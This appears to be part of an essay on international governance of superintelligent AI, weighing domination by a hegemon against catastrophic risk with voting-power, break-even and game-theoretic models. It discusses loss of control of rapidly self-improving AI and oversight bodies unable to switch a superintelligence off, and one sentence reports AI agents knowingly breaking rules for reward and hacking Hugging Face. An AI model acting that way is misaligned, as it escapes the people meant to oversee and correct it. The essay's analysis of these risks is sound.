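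MIRI's draft is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in what it forbids, because it would bar even the United States and China from building a superintelligence, but it is less equal in who runs it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the Executive Council on the IAEA's board, which has 35 members, but the council would start with two.

The draft would also preserve part of the leaders' advantage. Countries could keep using existing safe models but could not train new ones above the limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. A country without its own model of that size when the treaty took effect could not lawfully make one by the same method, though it might still be able to download someone else's.

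The Security Council's veto works differently because it blocks *action*. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If we ignore abstentions, a winning group must include all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, which can happen in 848 ways. Each permanent member is decisive in all 848 groups, and each elected member in only 84. On the Banzhaf index, a permanent member therefore has about ten times the power of an elected one.

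Kenya held an elected seat on the UN Security Council in 2021 and 2022. In February 2022, a few days after its ambassador gave a widely admired speech defending Ukraine's borders, Kenya voted for a resolution condemning Russia's invasion. Eleven members supported the resolution and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The seat let Kenya be heard but gave it no way to restrain a permanent member. An AI agency that had to ask the Security Council to enforce its findings would likewise be unable to punish the five permanent members, which include the two states with the best AI.

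### A right to override that nobody can use

Better voting rules would not be enough if weaker members lacked the means to use their rights. Rost (2026) makes this point in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* about a superintelligent AI that humans have given a limited role in government. Rost argues that a parliament's legal right to overrule the AI or switch it off is insufficient if the parliament lacks the practical capacity to do so.

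Rost compares this with a central bank. Members of parliament know less about money than central bankers do, but with the help of their own economists they can see whether the bank has met its inflation target. They can also question the governor and eventually replace him. These checks are fairly independent, so a governor who is secretive may still have to fear dismissal. With a superintelligence, the checks would tend to fail together, because a parliament that couldn't tell whether the AI was doing well would also have trouble judging its explanations and deciding when to dismiss it.

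The gap between states is usually much smaller than the one that concerns Rost, but it can have a similar effect. In 2005 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled largely in favour of Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, in a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling. The United States did not fully comply. Arbitrators then let Antigua suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property worth $21 million a year, partly because tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antiguans more than Americans. Years later Antigua had not suspended any. The European Union had used a similar right effectively in the 2003 steel dispute, just by threatening tariffs on Florida oranges.

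The equivalent in an AI agency would be a right to appeal when inspectors refused a training run. To appeal, the university in Nairobi would need access to the inspectors' evidence and experts who could show that its model was safe. If only American and Chinese laboratories had such experts, Kenya would have to ask for help from the states it was complaining about.

Unlike a parliament facing a superintelligence, Kenya could close much of this gap with money and training. The WTO's poorer members can already get cheap legal help from a dedicated centre in Geneva. An AI agency could fund a similar office of engineers who worked only for smaller states. This would not help if the agency relied on an AI that no human could understand, because Kenya's engineers would be in the same position as Rost's parliament.

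### What would make control non-dominating

States can have equal standing without Tuvalu being able to outvote India. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes systems in which groups of similar states must each approve a decision separately. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for example, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds even members that voted against it. Kenya could not block a decision alone, but rich countries would need the support of a majority of developing countries to pass one.

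The Montreal Protocol has eliminated nearly all use of the chemicals it covers, so shared control can be effective. But those chemicals gave no country a decisive military advantage, and companies soon found affordable substitutes. The United States and China would have much more to lose by letting a majority of developing countries block a decision on AI. They might refuse to join, and an agency without them would control very little frontier AI. More possible vetoes would also make it harder to tighten a limit quickly after someone found a more efficient way to train models.

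Independent review would let a country challenge a decision before judges whom the strongest members had not chosen. Review takes time, and it may require an agency to show evidence that reveals its sources or explains how to build something dangerous. One solution is to let inspectors stop a training run immediately but require them to justify the decision within a month, perhaps to a panel that hears secret evidence. The university in Nairobi could lose that month even if its model was harmless, but the delay seems acceptable if the agency pays compensation when it is wrong.

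The panel's decisions would have to be binding, because a hospital in Nairobi could not count on the politics being in its favour. In the European Union, if national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission must reconsider it but may keep it. Twelve parliaments reached that threshold in 2012 over a proposal on collective action such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among national governments. Rost concludes that the parliaments succeeded only because the politics already favoured them.

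A right to leave is easy to combine with a joint project but much harder to combine with a ban. CERN continued without Spain, which left in 1969 and came back in 1983. North Korea, however, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If one superintelligence would be enough to destroy everyone, a treaty that let members leave and build one would fail to prevent that. MIRI's draft deals with this by taking measures against non-members as well. Leaving would therefore not free a country from the regime's power, and the country would need some other protection that it could use while still a member, such as a vote or a court.

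An agency with a mandate only to inspect large training runs could not decide how Kenya's hospitals use AI. But cheaters can exploit such limits. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its main research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA later obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. Rost expects a superintelligent authority's mandate to grow for several reasons, including emergencies and the temptation to hand more tasks to something that does them well, and ordinary agencies face similar pressures.

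An expiry date is the simplest defence against this, because the agency would need its members' approval to continue. Forethought similarly wants the first AGI project to be explicitly temporary, with a permanent settlement later. But states that knew a ban might end in 2037 could spend 2036 preparing to race. An expiry date would protect small countries only if their votes counted at renewal and the agency had not by then become too strong to close.

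## Weighing domination against catastrophic risk

Someone can agree that a benevolent hegemon would dominate every other people and still want the world to have one. If several states have very powerful AI, they may race to improve it, fight over it, or let dangerous technology spread to people who would misuse it. Any of these could kill everyone, which would also leave no one free.

### The vulnerable world

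Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

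In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisational devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing terrible things, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their own security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade, so his argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction.

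Home-made bombs would be dangerous because anyone could use them. Bostrom also worries about technologies that give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped to deter surprise attacks because an attacker could not find and destroy them all. If both sides had been able to track each other's submarines, each might have attacked for fear that the other was about to.

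A single dominant power could deal with both dangers by banning a weapon, inspecting every state, and making each government police its own population. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He presents this only as a *pro tanto* reason for such a power and mentions reasons against it. One is that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology or interest group that captured it might remain in control permanently.

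The history of nuclear disarmament is his best evidence that rivals can't be trusted to save themselves. Both superpowers accepted for decades that they might annihilate each other, yet they achieved only limited cuts. He also thinks the world might have to prepare in advance, because warning of a new danger could come only hours or days before disaster.

How much domination this argument would justify depends on the danger the hegemon is meant to prevent. To prevent first strikes, it might only need the ability to step in, a power that republicans object to even when it is unused. To stop anyone anywhere from making a plague in a garage, it would need to watch everybody, and enforcing that surveillance would mean interfering with other peoples every day. Bostrom imagines each person wearing a tag with cameras and microphones round the neck while AI monitors the recordings. He calculates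 that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1% of world output. He compares a country that refused to join for the sake of privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

There may be ways to reduce catastrophic risk with less domination. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that people could keep using very capable AI through a central system that blocked dangerous requests. A laboratory in Nairobi could then ask for a new drug but not for a bioweapon, though it would still need somebody else's permission for its research.

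Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question. Replying to an earlier version in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. A single dominant power also does not always bring peace. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. But those wars were against much weaker opponents and did not threaten humanity, whereas a war with the Soviet Union would have.

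### A goal, a constraint or one value among several

Whether catastrophic risk could justify hegemony depends on how much priority non-domination has over other principles. In *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, Lovett and Whitfield (2013) describe republicanism as any doctrine that gives a central place to minimising domination as far as feasible. Some republicans may treat that principle as absolute, while others may treat it as one of many and give it only some priority when it conflicts with the rest.

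If the aim were simply to minimise domination, a world without people would be ideal, which is absurd. Republicans who see non-domination as a goal must therefore want there to be people who enjoy it. In *Republicanism*, Pettit treated non-domination as a goal of this kind, which institutions should promote. On this view, dominating some people could be right if it produced more freedom overall. But people under a hegemon also lack freedom, at least in what they decide together. Someone who cared only about promoting non-domination would therefore accept a hegemon only if it left people most of their freedom or gave their descendants a good chance of regaining it.

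If non-domination is a constraint, a state may not make itself the master of other peoples, even to prevent worse domination by someone else. Similarly, most people think the police may not frame an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill several people. A state that respected this constraint would not seek hegemony, and if it gained an overwhelming lead, it would have to share that lead or submit to outside control.

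Few people think moral constraints, such as one against domination, hold whatever the stakes. Many would let the police frame an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill a million people, but only if there was no other way to stop it. A state that claimed a similar exception for AI hegemony would have to show that it had no less dominating way to reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as a treaty with its rivals.

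The remaining view treats non-domination as one value to weigh against others, including survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls non-domination the paramount republican value, but even a paramount value may have to give way when enough else is at stake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who took an extreme position on this trade-off. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite opinion.

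### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what someone between these extremes would have to believe. Suppose the risk of extinction is 15% with several powers and 5% with one. Extinction is worth 0, free survival is worth 1, and survival under a benevolent hegemon is worth 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of that value that domination takes away.

- With several powers, the expected value is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85.
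- With a benevolent hegemon, it is 0.95 × (1 − *d*).

The two are equal when *d* = 1 − 0.85/0.95, or about 10.5%. The hegemon is preferable if domination costs less than that.

You can estimate your *d* by imagining that you live safely under the hegemon and are offered a gamble that would either free every people or kill everyone. If the highest risk of death you would accept is 10.5%, your *d* is 10.5%. Many people have taken risks of that size in wars of independence, but they were not risking the life of everyone on Earth.

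Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the hegemon turns tyrannical, and that life under the tyrant is worth 0, no better than extinction. The expected value of having one power falls to 0.95 × 0.9 × (1 − *d*), or 0.855 × (1 − *d*). The threshold for *d* is then 1 − 0.85/0.855, or about 0.6%. Almost everyone who thinks domination is bad at all would set *d* higher than that.

The general formula is

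*d* = 1 − (1 − *m*) / [(1 − *h*)(1 − *t*)]

where *m* is the extinction risk with several powers, *h* is the risk with one, and *t* is the chance of tyranny. The table shows how the threshold changes with other numbers. "None" means that the hegemon would be the worse choice even if domination cost nothing.

| Assumptions about extinction | Threshold with no chance of tyranny | Threshold with a 10% chance of tyranny |
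|---|---|---|
| 15% with several powers, 5% with one | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| 30% with several powers, 5% with one | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| 15% with several powers, 10% with one | 5.6% | None |
| 8% with several powers, 5% with one | 3.2% | None |
| 5% with several powers, 1.7% with one | 3.4% | None |

The result depends mainly on how much safer one power would be and how likely it is to become a tyrant. If the risk of catastrophe is 15% without a hegemon and 5% with one, and tyranny is as bad as extinction, any chance of tyranny above about 10.5% rules the hegemon out. If life under the tyrant were worth half as much as free life, a 10% chance of tyranny would lower the maximum acceptable loss from benevolent domination only from 10.5% to 6.1% of the value of a free life. If tyranny were clearly worse than extinction, the same chance would rule the hegemon out even if benevolent domination involved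 no loss.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use 15% for the chance of catastrophe if states race to superintelligence. This is not a forecast of extinction, because their catastrophes include a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive. They say median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, so the last row of the table uses that number.

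The calculation is biased against the hegemon in one way, because it assumes that people in a world of several powers are free. Suppose the domination Kenyans already live under reduces the value of their survival to 5% below that of free survival. With the original risks and no chance of tyranny, they should prefer the hegemon if domination under it would reduce that value by less than 15% in total.

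### Whether seeking hegemony raises the risk

The calculation compares two worlds but leaves out the risks of moving from one to the other. If the attempt to become a hegemon raised the risk of extinction in the hegemonic world from 5% to 10%, the threshold would fall to 5.6%, and a 10% chance of tyranny would remove it.

Katzke and Futerman think that trying to build superintelligence first would be very dangerous for the same reason that it looks attractive. If success would give a state a decisive military advantage, its nuclear-armed rivals would have a strong reason to stop it before it finished, perhaps by a cyberattack or a limited strike on its data centres. The state might avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have little reason to race. It might also keep the project secret, though its enormous data centres would be hard to hide. The rivals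 might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about losing control of AI. To overpower every other army and every other AI, the leader's system would probably have to improve extremely fast, and control methods that worked on one version might fail on the next. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a world in which AI can make one state a hegemon is also a world in which AI is especially likely to escape control. Anyone who assigns a low extinction risk to the hegemon therefore has to explain why such fast progress would still be safe.

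Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race risks defeat, war and loss of control, but they are less sure about war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be much more likely if it became clear that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also note that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents.

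Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would make the United States safer, because it could use some of the lead for extra safety work. A state that is a year ahead can pause for six months without losing its lead, unlike one that is only a week ahead. But, as Rendall and colleagues point out, he assumed that China would not start a war to prevent American superintelligence and that the United States could then impose its safety rules without sacrificing too much. He also assumed that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

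A defender of hegemony can reply that the race is happening anyway, so its dangers exist whether or not a particular state seeks hegemony. Rendall and colleagues doubt this too. They do not think China is clearly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and they attribute much of the lobbying behind the story of a race to the American technology industry. If they are right, an American bid for hegemony could create the rivalry that was meant to justify it. Their argument applies less to a state that pulled far ahead without trying to dominate anyone, since it would not have provoked a race on purpose, although its rivals might be just as frightened.

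### Whether rivals could agree to stop

The case for a hegemon would be much weaker if several powers could make themselves safer by agreeing not to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show that keeping such an agreement can be in a state's own interest, which answers the usual objection that each would cheat.

In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and ruins both. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is how bad a loss of control would be on the same scale. If the other state pauses, pausing is also the better choice when

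*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1, with *B* = (1 − *s*) / *σ*.

Here *W* is how much of the prize the winner takes, *s* is the chance that a winner that raced keeps control (0.85), and *P* is the state's chance of losing if both sides do the same thing. *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Suppose the states are equally matched (*P* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1). The formula then gives a threshold of about 1.6. Since losing safely is worth 0 here, neither state would break a mutual pause if it thought the drop from defeat to loss of control was at least 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. A government that believed "Better dead than Red" would set *C* at or below 0, and would race. If uncertainty doubled, the threshold would fall to about 0.8, because racing would be a less reliable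 way to win.

Another of their formulas gives the point at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. With the same numbers, that point is about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will make the same choice it expects the other to make, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". When one state is well ahead, they also find a possible outcome in which the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up.

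Katzke and Futerman also think the problem is one of trust. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it does better to hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each side enough confidence to hold back. But Katzke and Futerman assume that winning a race alone is worth far less than avoiding one, and a government confident of controlling its AI would reject that assumption.

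Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, such as the safety institutes that several countries set up after 2023. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model treats a state as a single player that chooses once, while real governments face elections and can change their minds. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so a ban might only delay it.

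In the model, a pause removes the risk of catastrophe but does not end the contest between the two states. One of them still wins eventually, and may leave the other with nothing. The pause would make it less urgent to accept a hegemon now, but it would not prevent one from emerging later. Other peoples would benefit from the extra time only if they used it to gain some control over the winner.

### How long domination would last

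Extinction is permanent, so the case for a hegemon is much stronger if domination would be temporary. Suppose domination halves the value of life while it lasts. If humanity has 1,000 years left and is dominated for 50 of them, it loses 2.5% of the total value, well below the original threshold of 10.5%. If domination lasts all 1,000 years, the loss is 50%.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for the hegemon only if those generations will be free. It makes survival more valuable, but if domination is permanent, it increases the loss from domination in the same proportion. Even if later generations are free, the people who lived through the 50 years of domination would lose half the value of those years, mostly for the sake of others.

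*Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could make states "more stable and totalitarian" than any before them. A benevolent hegemon might not be totalitarian, but its power could be just as stable. Normally a leading state declines as others catch up. A hegemon whose task was to keep anyone else from building dangerous AI could not let others catch up, so doing its job well would prolong its power. Even if it promised to step down once the danger had passed, it would be the one to decide when that had happened.

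A long hegemony also has more time to go wrong. If the chance of a turn to tyranny were 0.2% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 10% over 50 years and 63% over 500. Risk also accumulates in a world of several powers, and Rendall and colleagues think it nearly certain that nuclear deterrence will fail eventually. The comparison over centuries therefore depends on which yearly risk people could reduce. A hegemon might be worth having for a few dangerous decades if it used them to develop good defences against plagues and rogue AI, and then gave up its power.

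### Whether secure power would turn out well

A 10% chance of tyranny may be too pessimistic. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about one person controlling a loyal superintelligence (ASI), argues that "secure power probably purifies". Past rulers did terrible things largely because they feared rivals, wanted other people's land and labour, and listened to flatterers. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. A ruler with a superintelligence would have nobody to fear and could get honest answers. He could also make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and the essay suggests that most people would be generous if it cost them so little.

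The essay puts the chance of very bad outcomes at 1–10%. With the original extinction risks, a 1% chance of tyranny gives a threshold of 9.6%, and a 10% chance gives 0.6%. Even an optimist's range is therefore too wide to settle the question. Some of the very bad outcomes might also be worse than extinction. The essay still favors slowing down or pausing AI, and it defends concentrated power mainly against the alternative of giving many people AI that can invent new weapons.

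A companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, includes the objection that a secure ruler may never ask the AI to help him become a better person. Asking would be easy, but most people wouldn't think of it.

The essay's argument also fits a dictator much better than a state, because it relies on one person having decades or centuries of safety in which to reflect. A president with a four-year term and an election to fight has neither the time nor the security. A democratic hegemon would therefore be unlikely to improve in this way unless it stopped being democratic, which its defenders hope to avoid.

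Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* supports spreading power more widely. It puts the ideal number of powerholders at about 10,000 to a million, considering only how moral diversity affects the chance of a near-best future, and assuming that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. A democratic hegemon would have far more voters than that, but they would all come from one country and would probably be less morally diverse than a random sample of humanity.

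### Who may decide for everyone else

Kenyans could die in a catastrophe that other states caused, or lose their independence to a state trying to prevent one. A government that seeks hegemony decides for them that safety is worth domination, but a government that keeps racing its rivals also imposes a decision on them, that its own independence is worth some risk to their lives.

The leading state's calculation may also be wrong for everyone else. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. But suppose a Kenyan sees little difference between American and Chinese dominance, and thinks China would be equally likely to lose control. For her,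 the American project raises the risk of death from 2% (10% of 20%) to 10% and brings almost no benefit.

Interested parties would also supply most of the estimates. A state that wants hegemony has reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals and to trust itself too much. In the original example, lowering the chance of tyranny from 10% to 5% raises the threshold from 0.6% to 5.8%. Nobody can measure the chance of tyranny accurately enough to tell 5% from 10%, so even an honest government could easily reach the answer it wanted.

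An ambulance crew may treat an unconscious man without his consent because they can't ask him and he would almost certainly agree. If he were awake, they would have to ask. Other peoples can be asked, and a state that expects to gain overwhelming power has time to consult them before it does. Bostrom's warning that a disaster might come within hours of a discovery is a good reason to ask early. A race would make this harder. Katzke and Futerman expect that states in a race would develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input, so even the winner's own citizens would have little say.

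Peoples would disagree about whether protection from catastrophe justifies accepting a hegemon. Estonians, with Russia next door, might accept one more readily than people who had recently escaped colonial rule. But the hegemon could not protect the whole world from extinction while leaving out the peoples who refused its protection. If every people had to agree, one government could block a measure that might save everyone. A vote by a large majority of peoples seems fairer, though the outvoted peoples would still have a complaint about living under a power they had rejected.

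A majority might reasonably vote to accept a hegemon for ten years, on condition that it then held another vote. The first vote would give its power a more legitimate origin, but nobody can force a hegemon to keep such a condition, so after ten years the voters could only hope that it did.
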